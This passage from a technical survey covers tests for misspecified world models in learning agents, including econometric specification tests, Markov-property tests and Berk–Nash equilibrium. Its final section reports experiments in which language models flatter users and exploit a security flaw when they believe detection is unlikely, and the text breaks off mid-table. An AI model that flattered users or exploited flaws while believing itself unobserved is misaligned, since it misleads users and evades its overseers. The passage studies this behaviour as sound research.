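Disagreement can also vanish when the model class is adequate but the data are uninformative. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a world with two regions and a hidden fair coin. All the training data come from the first region, where outcomes are random and unrelated to the coin. The agent has to make a prediction in the second region, where the outcome matches the coin with probability 1 − ε.

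Since the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, its best forecast is one half. The mutual information between the coin and the outcome is ln 2 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.368 nats. Data from the first region never reduce it, but a few observations from the second would remove most of it, and without noise a single observation would reveal how the coin landed. Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young proves that this definition and measure are inconsistent, and separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce.

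An ensemble that represented the situation correctly would contain some models that predict 0.9 and others that predict 0.1, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. Young's first theorem on ensembles applies when training reliably finds the single best predictor. Every model then converges to the same forecast of one half, so disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty doesn't change. In experiments with ensembles of eight small networks, repeated ten times, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

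The second theorem concerns models with more weights than data points, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If gradient descent trains a linear model from random weights with standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at an input x is

α²‖Px‖²,

where P keeps only the directions that the training data leave unconstrained. In those directions, each model simply keeps its initial weights. If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's figure is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Young tested this with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 models. The formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9 percent while α varied about 300-fold. The variance was correct only when α happened to equal τ.

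Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. Young's second theorem shows that this isn't always safe, because disagreement left over from the starting weights can be far larger than the real uncertainty.

Young also proves that uninformative data can never reduce the true uncertainty and usually increase it. In one example with Gaussian processes, the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of data points grew from 2 to 32. So if the true uncertainty falls significantly as data accumulate, the data must be informative about the question. A test based on this detected informative data in all ten runs that had them and gave no false positives in ten runs with uninformative data. But computing the true uncertainty requires knowing every possible world and its prior probability, and uncertainty that stays flat doesn't prove that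 the data are uninformative.

Young's first theorem assumes that the model class contains the best possible predictor, so it doesn't cover structural misspecification either. But its proof requires only that all the models converge to the same limit. In a misspecified class with a unique best-fitting member, the models all converge to that member, so their disagreement still vanishes.

### Where disagreement is informative

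One defence of ensembles is that modern networks are flexible enough to make structural error small. Jiménez and colleagues largely accept this, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function, and they think other kinds of bias deserve more attention. Kato and colleagues object that the theorem behind the claim doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that the network may need an exponential number of units. Flexibility also can't make up for a missing input or an unsuitable form of output. A network of any size that doesn't receive the last look will predict one half at the gate. At the fork in the road, a very flexible network that outputs a single Gaussian will still centre it between the lanes.

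A structural fault can produce unfamiliar inputs, on which separately trained networks may disagree. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) use this in physics in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*. They train networks on simulated data to infer a simulator's parameters from an observation. If the simulator leaves something out, the real observation may look unlike anything in the training data. To measure disagreement, they calculate the KL divergence between the distributions that each pair of networks infers. A large divergence means that the two can't both be close to the correct answer, but a small one doesn't guarantee that either is, as they acknowledge, because all the networks could converge to the same wrong answer.

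The same method might work at the gate. Suppose several networks learn to infer p from simulated records of independent looks. Very few of those records would have as few as 30 switches, so the networks might give different estimates of p for the real record. But they would agree if each had learned only to count open looks, which is all the simulated records require.

Disagreement can also be a poor guide to which data to collect. In experiments on synthetic data, *REALITrees* (2026) tested strategies that select the examples on which an ensemble of decision trees disagrees most. When the model class was completely misspecified, every such strategy did worse than passive sampling, which ignores disagreement.

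### Ensembles with different structures

Disagreement is more likely to expose a structural fault if the models differ in structure. Suppose an ensemble at the gate contains the agent's independent model and a persistent one, which learns separate probabilities for what follows open and closed looks. After an open look, the independent model gives the gate about a 0.5 chance of being open, and the persistent model gives it about 0.7. After a closed look, the chances are about 0.5 and 0.3. The mutual information is 0.021 nats in both cases. Unlike the disagreement among bootstrap copies, this doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so it is about four times as large as theirs after 101 looks and about 400 times as large after 10,001. If two models still disagree about a situation after seeing a lot of data on it, at least one of them probably has the wrong structure.

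The agent needs outcomes to find out which model is right. With uniform priors on the learned probabilities, the persistent model gives the record nearly 800 times the probability that the independent model does. An agent that weighted the models accordingly would go if the look was open and wait if it was closed. Even equal weights would be enough, since the average forecast after an open look is 0.6, which gives going an expected value of +0.12. Adding the persistent model enlarged the hypothesis class to include the true model.

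Models can also differ in their causal graphs, which specify what influences what. The agent in the earlier example goes to the gate if it last saw it open and waits otherwise. In one model, an open gate tends to stay open, while in the other, going to the gate tends to open it. Both models fit the agent's record equally well and agree about every situation it meets. But if the agent went right after seeing the gate closed, the chance of an open gate would be 0.3 under the first model and 0.7 under the second. A tester should therefore compare such models on actions the agent hasn't taken, and a later section explains how to choose those actions.

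There is little evidence on how well structural diversity works in practice. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) trained seven kinds of model, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and a neural network, and compared their disagreement on 60 pairs of materials with how hard each pair was to predict. The pooled correlation was 0.62, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79. The correlation exceeded 0.60 in three of the four systems of materials, but in the fourth it was −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 pairs. The paper says a reasonable analyst would provisionally conclude that disagreement predicts difficulty.

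Agreement among diverse models is weak evidence that they are right if they all omit the same variable. At the gate that copies its state from two steps earlier, the last look doesn't help predict the current state, so the persistent model learns to predict one half, as the independent model does. A neural network, a decision tree and a Gaussian process would also predict one half if the last look were their only input. All five would be wrong by 0.2 because none receives the look before last. Only a model with a longer memory would disagree, and someone would have to suspect the fault before adding one.

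## Applying specification tests from econometrics

A tester who can't think of a rival model can still test the agent's assumptions directly. Econometricians have developed many specification tests for this purpose, and most of them compare two quantities that must agree if the assumptions hold. The tester calculates both from the record and checks whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero.

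Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, gave this idea its best-known general form. Some tests target a stated alternative, while others, as *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) points out, have no explicit alternative at all. Six well-known tests differ mainly in what they compare:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Counterpart in a learned transition model |
|---|---|---|
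| Hausman | A precise estimate and a more robust one have the same target | Fit a parameter to all the data, then to a part where the suspected fault would change it |
| Information matrix | The log-likelihood's curvature matches the variance of its slope | Make this comparison for a few chosen parameters |
| RESET | Powers of the predictions don't help predict the outcome | Regress errors in the predicted next state on powers of that prediction |
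| Sargan–Hansen | One parameter value satisfies every moment condition | Check that braking, turning and accelerating imply the same friction |
| Bierens | The average error is zero whatever the inputs | Multiply prediction errors by many functions of the state and action |
| Vuong | Two models are equally close to the truth in KL divergence | Compare the log losses of two world models on the same transitions |

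### Comparing two estimates

The Hausman test needs two estimators of the same parameter. The efficient estimator relies on all the model's assumptions, so it is the most precise one available if they hold, but it can be biased if they fail. The robust estimator doesn't rely on the suspect assumption. With β̂₀ as the efficient estimate, β̂₁ as the robust one and q = β̂₁ − β̂₀, the statistic is

m = qᵀ V(q)⁻¹ q, where V(q) = V(β̂₁) − V(β̂₀).

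If the assumptions hold, m approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each parameter compared. The variance formula is simple even though both estimates come from the same data, and Hausman's 1976 working paper explains why. If the gap were correlated with the efficient estimate, subtracting a suitable multiple of the gap would make that estimate more precise, but no unbiased estimate can be more precise than an efficient one.

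For the gate, the efficient estimate of p is the share of all looks that found it open, 51/101 or 0.505. If the looks are independent, the share of open looks followed by another open look, 35/50 or 0.70, estimates the same p. The estimates have variances of 0.25/101 and 0.25/50, so their difference of 0.195 has a standard error of √(0.0050 − 0.0025), or about 0.050. This gives a z of about 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001.

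The test depends heavily on the choice of robust estimate. Suppose the tester instead fitted a persistent chain and used its switching rates to estimate how often the gate is open in the long run. The estimate would be 0.5, almost the same as 0.505, and the gap would stay close to zero however long the record was. Hausman notes the same problem in ordinary regression, where correlated errors leave both estimates unbiased.

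The robust estimate must also be reasonably precise. If the tester used only ten open looks, seven of them followed by another, the standard error of the gap would be 0.15 and z would be 1.3. Hausman therefore recommends checking the standard error whenever the test does not reject. A small gap with a small standard error is some evidence for the model, but a large standard error means the test had little power.

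The test does not require the robust estimate to be right when the model is wrong. For example, 0.70 is a worse estimate of the gate's long-run open rate than 0.505. According to the encyclopedia article *Hausman Tests*, the econometrician Halbert White extended the method to pairs of estimators that may both be wrong under misspecification. The misspecification only has to affect the two estimators differently.

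One of Hausman's applications, to panel data that follow the same individuals over time, carries over well to robots. A random-effects model assumes that each individual's lasting peculiarities are unrelated to the inputs. A fixed-effects estimate avoids this assumption by using only changes within each individual. In one of the working paper's examples, comparing the two estimates decisively rejected the random-effects model. A developer who pools data from a fleet of robots may make the same assumption, which would fail if robots with worn brakes also tended to drive slowly.

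The simple variance formula can fail when errors are correlated over time or their variance changes. Arellano (1993) explains that the usual variances are then invalid and neither estimator is necessarily more efficient, and derives a version of the test that allows for both problems. Correlation isn't an issue when testing independence itself, because the null hypothesis rules it out, but it would matter to someone using a persistent gate's record to test a different assumption.

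### The information matrix test

White proposed the information matrix test in 1982. It uses the score s_t, which is the slope of the log-likelihood of observation t with respect to the parameter θ. If the model is right, the variance of the score at the true parameter equals the average curvature:

E[ s_t² ] = −E[ ∂s_t/∂θ ].

The curvature determines how precise the estimate should be under the model, while the variance of the score reflects how much the data actually vary. To form the statistic, the tester averages the difference between the two over the record, squares that average, and divides by the average's estimated variance. With k parameters, both are matrices with k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, and the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each entry tested.

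For a Gaussian model with a fitted mean and variance, the test checks the skewness and kurtosis of the data. It would detect the fault at the fork in the road because the fourth power of a standardised error averages 3 for a Gaussian, but only 1 when the car always turns fully left or fully right.

The information matrix test cannot detect misspecification in a model that gives the gate a fixed probability p of being open at each look. The score is 1/p if the gate is open and −1/(1 − p) if it is closed. The squared score, 1/p² or 1/(1 − p)², equals the curvature of the log-likelihood (its negative second derivative), so the difference between them is zero for every look in any record.

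Allowing for serial dependence restores the test's power. The tester replaces the variance of individual scores with their long-run variance, which includes the covariance between looks at different times. The correlation between looks k steps apart is 0.4ᵏ, which multiplies the variance by (1 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 2.33. The standard error of the open rate rises from about 0.050 to 0.076, so the two sides no longer match. A simple test is to multiply consecutive scores and average the products. With p = 0.5, each product is +4 if the gate kept its state and −4 if it switched. The 70 stays and 30 switches give an average of 1.6. The standard error under the model is 0.4, so z is 4.

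A tester can also treat a whole episode as one observation. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) describes this use for studies that follow many people over time. Across separate episodes of ten looks each, the number of open looks would have a variance of about 5.3, compared with 2.5 under the agent's model. With enough episodes, the standard test can detect that difference.

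The test has a poor record in practice, though. Golden and colleagues report that for many years few researchers used it outside linear regression because it was unstable, possibly due to its many degrees of freedom. For a network with a million weights, the test would compare about 500 billion distinct entries. Golden and colleagues developed versions that test selected combinations of entries. In simulations with logistic regression, all of these worked well in the larger samples, and those with fewer degrees of freedom worked better. Their theory also assumes that the best-fitting parameters are locally unique. This is rarely true of a large neural network, because many settings of the weights can give the same predictions. Testing a few interpretable parameters is therefore more realistic than testing all the weights.

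### Tests based on moment conditions

A moment condition is an average that must be zero if the model's assumptions hold. RESET, which James Ramsey introduced in 1969, uses conditions based on the model's own predictions. The tester fits the model, adds the squares and cubes of its predictions as extra inputs, and fits it again. With RSS₀ and RSS₁ as the sums of squared errors before and after, n observations and k original coefficients, the statistic is

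F = [ (RSS₀ − RSS₁)/2 ] / [ RSS₁/(n − k − 2) ].

A large F means the extra inputs reduced the error by more than chance would. RESET is good at detecting missing curvature. For example, a car's braking distance rises roughly with the square of its speed, so a model that makes it proportional to speed would probably fail the test. But RESET can miss an omitted variable that is unrelated to the predictions. It can't run at the gate, because the agent predicts the same p at every step and powers of a constant are also constants.

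The Sargan–Hansen test, which grew out of work by Denis Sargan in 1958 and Lars Peter Hansen in 1982, applies when a model has more moment conditions than parameters. If ḡ(θ) contains the sample averages that should be zero, the tester finds the θ that brings them closest to zero together and calculates

J = n ḡ(θ̂)ᵀ W ḡ(θ̂),

where W is the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. If a single θ satisfies all the conditions, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of conditions minus the number of parameters.

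The gate agent has one parameter, so two conditions are enough for a test. Its average error must be zero after an open look and after a closed one. The best compromise is p = 0.5, which leaves average errors of +0.2 and −0.2. Each has a variance of 0.25/50 under the model, so J = 0.04/0.005 + 0.04/0.005 = 16, and the p-value is about 0.00006. If the only condition were that the overall average error is zero, some p would always satisfy it exactly and J would be zero. The test can also miss a fault that biases every condition towards the same wrong parameter value.

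Herman Bierens went further in 1982 with a test of whether the average error is zero for every value of the inputs x. No finite list of averages can check this in general, so his statistic combines infinitely many:

I = ∫ | n^(−1/2) Σ r_t exp(i τᵀx_t) |² dμ(τ),

where r_t is the residual, i is the square root of −1, and μ gives a weight to each frequency τ. In practice, the tester approximates the integral with a sample of frequencies and finds the threshold by simulation. With bounded inputs, if the average error depends on x in any way, almost every frequency will eventually reveal it.

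This guarantee covers only average errors and only the inputs in x. The test would miss the fault at the fork, where the average error is zero whatever came before. With the last look as its only input, the test reduces to the two averages in the Sargan–Hansen example, so it would detect the gate agent's fault but miss the fault that arises when the gate copies its state from two steps earlier. Adding the look before last as an input would fix that, but the tester needs more data for each additional input.

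### Comparing two models that may both be wrong

Quang Vuong's test, from 1989, compares two models without assuming that either is right. If ℓ_t is the first model's log probability for outcome t minus the second's, the statistic is

z = Σ ℓ_t / (ω√n),

where ω is the standard deviation of ℓ_t. If the two models are equally close to the truth, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

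The tester could compare the agent's model of the gate with a forecaster that fixes the persistence at 0.7. The forecaster gains 0.34 nats when the gate keeps its state and loses 0.51 when it switches. Over the 100 transitions, ℓ_t averages 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.39, so z is about 2.1 and the p-value about 0.03. This result is weaker than the earlier ones because rejecting the agent's model requires evidence that the forecaster is closer to the truth, not just that independence is false.

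If the persistence were free to vary, the second model would include independence as a special case, and the normal distribution used in Vuong's test would no longer apply. The usual test statistic for such nested models is twice the log of the likelihood ratio. Here it is 16.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.00005.

A Vuong test can't detect a fault that both models share. For example, the agent's model and a fitted persistent chain share a fault at the gate that copies its state from two steps earlier.

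### Testing whether the agent's state is complete

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms make the Markov assumption, which says that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test of this assumption for records of states and actions. Write S_t for the state at step t and X_t for the state and action together. The test is based on the average product of a forward error and a backward error:

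Γ = average of { f(S_{t+q+1}) − E[ f(S_{t+q+1}) | X_{t+q} ] } × { g(X_{t−1}) − E[ g(X_{t−1}) | X_t ] }.

The forward error is the part of a later state that the step just before it can't predict. The backward error is the part of an earlier step that the step just after it can't reconstruct. Under the Markov assumption the two are unrelated, so Γ should be close to zero for any functions f and g and any delay q. The test has six steps:

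1. Choose many pairs of functions f and g. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of complex exponentials, like those in the Bierens test.
2. Divide the trajectories into groups. They used three.
3. For each group, train a forward and a backward predictor on the other groups. They used random forests, which average many decision trees.
4. Calculate Γ on the trajectories left out of training, for each pair of functions and each delay from 0 to 8.
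5. Scale each Γ by the square root of the number of products in it, and take the largest absolute value.
6. Simulate how large this maximum would be under the Markov assumption, and reject if the real one exceeds the chosen threshold.

Using two predictors protects the test from an error in one of them, because Γ averages zero if either is right. Suppose the forward predictor at the gate wrongly gives 0.5 every time, but the backward predictor correctly gives a probability of 0.7 that the look before an open one was also open. With f and g equal to 1 for open and 0 for closed, the product still averages zero. If both predictors always gave 0.5, it would average 0.04, and a long record would produce a false alarm.

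The gate should pass this test, because the last look contains everything in the record that helps predict the next one. The test evaluates the choice of state, not how the model uses it. To expose the gate agent's fault, the tester would have to use the empty state in the agent's own model. The test would then multiply consecutive errors, as the Ljung–Box test does.

For the gate that copies its state from two steps earlier, the last look alone is not a Markov state. The average product is 0.10, about four standard errors from zero on a record of 101 looks. A gate that is harder to detect tends to copy the state from two steps earlier after an open look and reverse it after a closed one, each with probability 0.7. These two effects cancel when q = 0. The test can detect this gate with q = 1 because looks three steps apart match 58 percent of the time, but it would need about 625 looks for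 comparable evidence.

Shi and colleagues first tried the test on simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. With 10 to 20 patients and 1,344 hourly measurements each, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended level in almost all cases, and power rose with the number of patients. They also simulated a game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors and the agent hears the correct location only 70 percent of the time. In this game, no fixed number of past sounds is a complete state. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected well over half the time in almost all cases. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended level.

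They then used real data from six people with type 1 diabetes, followed for eight weeks. They tested states containing one hour of history, then two, and so on, until the test no longer rejected. The p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a threshold of 0.01 they chose four hours. An insulin policy learned from four-hour states had the highest estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour.

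The evidence for exactly four hours is not strong. The estimated value varied irregularly with the number of hours (−57.5 for two, −63.8 for three and −54.9 for eight), and all the figures come from the same six people. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a newer test, which replaces the random forests with networks that generate samples of the next or previous observation. Its p-values on the diabetes data were 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for one to four hours. At a threshold of 0.05 this test also selects four hours, but at the original threshold of 0.01 it would select three hours or fewer.

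These newer p-values appear in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025), a survey by a co-author of both tests. Shi considers them more reliable because the 2020 test sometimes raised too many false alarms in simulations. Shi also acknowledges that both tests miss violations that leave Γ at zero for every pair of functions and every delay, and mentions a 2024 method that selects the history length without hypothesis tests, as well as separate tests for dynamics that change over time.

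The 2020 test's conditions also limit its use on agents. The actions must come from a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, and an agent that is still learning breaks this condition. Shi and colleagues also assume that the state's distribution doesn't change over time, although they say the test remains valid without this assumption.

A simpler alternative is to score how much history improves prediction. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) trains a random forest on the current observation and action, then measures how much two earlier steps help a linear model predict the remaining errors. When Mysore hid the velocities in CartPole, the score rose from 0 to 0.42 for a trained policy, and adding two past observations to the agent's input raised its reward from 43 to the maximum of 500.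 With a random policy, the score was only 0.002, even though the velocities were also hidden.

The score did much worse in a broader evaluation. Mysore added increasingly correlated noise to observations in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score rose with the correlation in seven of them, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore attributes this to the forest fitting the pattern in the noise in simple tasks, which leaves nothing for the linear model to fit. That is plausible, but Mysore left the obvious check, using a less flexible forest, to future work. The method also has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, so a low score is not good evidence that the state is complete.

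When a world has few states, a tester can use the tests in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026), which check whether a Markov chain belongs to a stated class. They have a guaranteed false-alarm rate and can be applied as the data arrive. The gate agent's class consists of the chains in which the next look is equally likely to find the gate open whether the last look found it open or closed.

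### Testing whether actions affect future states

An agent may also be wrong about what its actions do. In a contextual bandit, actions affect only the immediate reward. In a general Markov decision process, they can also affect future states, so the agent needs to plan ahead. An agent that wrongly assumes it is in a bandit may never learn the best policy, even with unlimited data, while the opposite mistake only slows learning.

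Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, test the bandit assumption with a Bayes factor, the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The null hypothesis is

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s) for every action a.

Under this hypothesis, the tester pools the transitions from each state. Under the alternative, each action has its own transition probabilities. When there are two possible next states and the prior is uniform, a sequence with m transitions to one and n to the other has probability

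m! n! / (m + n + 1)!.

Multiplying these probabilities over all states, or over all pairs of states and actions, gives the probability of the record under each hypothesis.

The gate record provides no evidence either way, because the agent always waited. The agent that goes when it sees the gate open and waits when it sees it closed also provides none, because it takes only one action in each state. In both cases the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

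Suppose instead that the agent had gone after 25 of the open looks and waited after the other 25, and had split its actions the same way after closed looks. If the gate kept its state 18 times out of 25 in one group and 17 in the other, the record would favour the bandit hypothesis by about 9 to 1. If the gate, whatever its previous state, was next open 18 times out of 25 when the agent went and 7 when the agent waited, the record would favour an effect of actions by about 1,700 to 1.

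This would not reveal the agent's original fault, because both hypotheses allow the next state to depend on the current one. Changing the hypotheses would reveal it. The comparison of the independent and persistent models in the previous section, which favoured persistence by nearly 800 to 1, is a Bayes factor of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues also let the agent act on the result by choosing at random between a bandit algorithm and an MDP algorithm at the start of each episode, weighted by the current probability of each hypothesis. They tested this on a simulated river, where a swimmer must make a series of good moves to reach a large reward, and on a simulated app that sends messages to encourage walking. Their method consistently did better than whichever algorithm made the wrong assumption. But when actions had only a weak effect, the probability of the bandit hypothesis fell very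 slowly, and in the walking app the MDP algorithm alone sometimes did better than their method.

Known facts about the world can make the test more efficient. In the walking app, for example, messages can't change the weather or the time of day, so the researchers left those variables out of the test. They also assumed that the dynamics don't change over time. If the dynamics and the agent's choice of actions both changed, a tester could mistake the change in the world for an effect of the actions.

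### Moment conditions from a Bellman equation

Many agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s, a_t = a ],

where r_t is the immediate reward and V(s) is the value of state s under the policy in question. The temporal-difference error compares the two sides on a single transition:

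δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t).

If the value function is right and the state is complete, δ_t averages zero whatever happened earlier. So for any function f of the history H_t, up to and including the current action,

E[ δ_t f(H_t) ] = 0.

Each choice of f gives a moment condition that the tester can use in a Sargan–Hansen or Bierens test. Successive errors are uncorrelated under the null hypothesis, so the tester does not need to correct for correlation between them.

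The policy of always going illustrates this at the gate. The record contains no rewards for going, but the looks show what they would have been. Under the agent's model, going is worth −0.089 per step, whatever the last look showed. Since V is the same everywhere, the future values cancel, leaving δ_t = r_t + 0.089. This error averages zero over the record, but it averages +0.43 after an open look and −0.45 after a closed one. With those two averages as moment conditions, J is again about 16. The policy of always waiting would reveal nothing, because its rewards and values are always zero.

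The choice of f helps locate the fault. If δ_t is related to the current state or action, the value function is wrong, although the cause could be the transition model, the reward model or incomplete training. If δ_t is related only to older history, the state is probably missing something.

At least some of the functions must be new to the agent. Some training methods choose the value function so that δ_t is uncorrelated with the agent's own features on the training data, even if the model is wrong. In a noisy world, the average of δ_t² is large even when the value function is perfect, so a large average is not evidence of a fault. Multiplying δ_t by a function of the past, instead of squaring it, lets the noise average out.

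Researchers have used these conditions more to evaluate policies than to test world models. Shi's survey, for example, lists a 2020 method based on kernel Bellman statistics among techniques for calculating confidence intervals for a policy's value. Bellman conditions also detect only errors that affect value. A model could be wrong about which of two equally valuable states comes next and still satisfy every condition. The error would matter only once the agent had a goal that made one of those states more valuable.

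## Collecting data that can expose the fault

A valid test can still miss a large fault because it can use only the data the agent has collected. The agent uses the model under test to choose its actions, and those actions determine much of what it observes. A wrong model can therefore lead the agent to avoid actions that would reveal the fault.

### A gate the agent rarely sees

Suppose the gate works as before, but the agent gets a look only at every tenth step. After each look it can wait, or it can go to the gate for the next step and see its state then. At that spacing, the correlation between successive looks falls from 0.4 to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. To detect a correlation ρ between successive looks with 80 percent power, at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, a tester needs about (1.96 + 0.84)²/ρ² looks:

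| Steps between looks | Correlation | Looks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 310 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 700 million |

The gate is the same in every row. If a step lasted one minute, collecting the data for the last row would take more than 13,000 years. With a record of ordinary length, the test would reject the model about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as if the model were right.

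If the agent went to the gate right after a look, it would get two looks in a row, and about 50 such pairs would reveal the fault. But its estimate of p is near 0.5, so it expects to lose about 0.1 on each trip and never goes. Curiosity wouldn't help either, because under its model it would learn no more about p from a trip than from the next free look.

The agent is right about the average loss per trip, so 50 trips would lose about 5 in total. It could then make trips only after open looks, earn 0.17 per look on average, and recover the loss within about 30 looks. It can't foresee this gain because the gain is zero under every hypothesis in its class.

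### Self-confirming behaviour and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Behaviour is self-confirming if the agent's beliefs correctly predict the results of the actions it takes, and those actions are the best ones given its beliefs. Its beliefs about other actions can be wrong. Waiting at the rarely seen gate is effectively self-confirming, because the model diverges from the truth by less than 6 billionths of a nat per look.

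Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended this idea to agents that may be wrong even about the actions they take. Checking whether a policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium takes four steps:

1. Write σ(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a after signal s.
2. For each member θ of the class, average its divergence from the truth over the signals and actions that occur under the policy: K(σ, θ) = Σ P(s) σ(a|s) D( q(·|s,a) ‖ p(·|s,a,θ) ).
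3. Find the members with the smallest K. These are the best-fitting members for the data this policy generates.
4. Check whether some belief confined to those members makes every action the policy takes optimal. If so, the policy is an equilibrium.

An action the agent never takes has zero weight in K, so the data don't restrict the agent's beliefs about that action any further than the model class already does.

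Always waiting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium at both the original gate and the rarely seen one, because the best-fitting member is p = 0.5 and waiting is optimal at that value. An outside tester can find the fault in the record from the original gate, even though the agent won't correct it, but the record from the rarely seen gate contains no evidence of the fault.

The best-fitting member can change with the policy. Suppose the agent went to the rarely seen gate after every open look. Two-thirds of its observations would be scheduled looks, half of them open, and one-third would be trips. The gate would be open on 70 percent of those trips, so the best-fitting p would rise to 0.567. This is above the agent's threshold of 0.545, so it would start going after closed looks too, where it loses 0.54 on average. Going after every look would bring p back to 0.5 and the agent would stop going, so neither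 policy is an equilibrium.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that their framework always has an equilibrium, although the agent may have to randomise, and that if behaviour settles down, it does so at an equilibrium. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) studies which equilibria an agent can end up in. An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under every best-fitting member, as waiting is at the gate. For some initial beliefs, such an equilibrium is almost certain to be the long-run outcome. If the agent thinks its actions don't affect outcomes, the equilibrium has some chance of being the long-run outcome for any initial belief.

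Experimenting doesn't necessarily correct the agent. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. It assumes that average demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true averages would require a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside those ranges. If the monopolist always charged 2, its best-fitting line would predict 10 sales at the high price, so it would switch to 10. If it always charged 10, 2 would look more profitable under all its best-fitting lines. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 about once in 36 periods and believes that a is 40 and b is 3⅓.

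The monopolist keeps experimenting without correcting its model, but a tester would detect the fault from the same data. The model predicts 6.7 sales at the high price, while actual sales average 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Sales in a single period at the high price would typically be more than four standard deviations below the prediction.

### Experiments with language models

Xu and colleagues used this theory to explain why language models flatter users, state falsehoods confidently and deceive. A response is the action, the feedback on it is the consequence, and the true process is whatever produces the feedback, such as human raters or a reward model. Their version also covers behaviour that never settles. An action can persist if it belongs to a set of actions, each optimal under some belief fitted to data that the set generates.

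In their model of flattery, an assistant can agree with a mistaken user or correct the user. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The assistant's class has only one parameter. It assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both. If the assistant agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting member is

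θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and the assistant agrees whenever θ* is above one half.

Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8. An assistant that always agrees infers that θ is 0.6, concludes that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. Its belief fits its data perfectly, so no test on that data has any power. About a dozen corrections would reveal the error. An assistant that starts by correcting users infers that θ is 0.2 and keeps correcting them. If both probabilities are below one half, each action makes the other look better, so the assistant switches back and forth. Honesty is the only behaviour that can persist when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. An assistant with a correct model would settle on honesty whenever p_H is greater than p_S.

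The researchers tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They told each model to maximise a user satisfaction score and showed it the results of its last ten choices. They used a 10 × 10 grid of approval probabilities, with ten runs of 50 choices at each point. The two experiments together covered over 1.5 million interactions.

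The results largely matched the predictions. The median rate of flattery was near zero when only honesty had a high approval rate, and near 100% when only flattery did. Runs varied much more when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

But the same pattern could arise without a misspecified model. Suppose an agent learns a separate approval rate for each action, starts from a uniform prior, remembers only its last ten results and always picks the action that looks better. If both rates are high, it tends to stay with whichever action it tried first. If both are low, it keeps switching, because the action it is trying soon looks worse than the other, whose results it has mostly forgotten. The agent's hypothesis class contains the truth, and its only faults are a short memory and a failure to explore.

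A different experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model sees ten corrections, eight of them approved, and then has to choose between agreeing and an option that scores 1 with a stated probability of 0.35. Starting from uniform priors, the one-parameter agent would estimate a 0.25 chance that agreement is approved and take the other option, while the agent with separate rates would estimate a 0.5 chance and agree.

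In the second experiment, the models could report a security flaw for a certain reward of 10, or exploit it for 100 if they escaped detection and −100 if they didn't. Exploiting pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. Xu and colleagues used system prompts to set three kinds of belief:

| Belief about the risk of getting caught | Behaviour as the true risk rose from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
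| Below 10 percent | Exploited nearly every time, even when capture was certain |
| Observed frequency, limited to 10–60 percent | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often not reliably honest above 0.45 |
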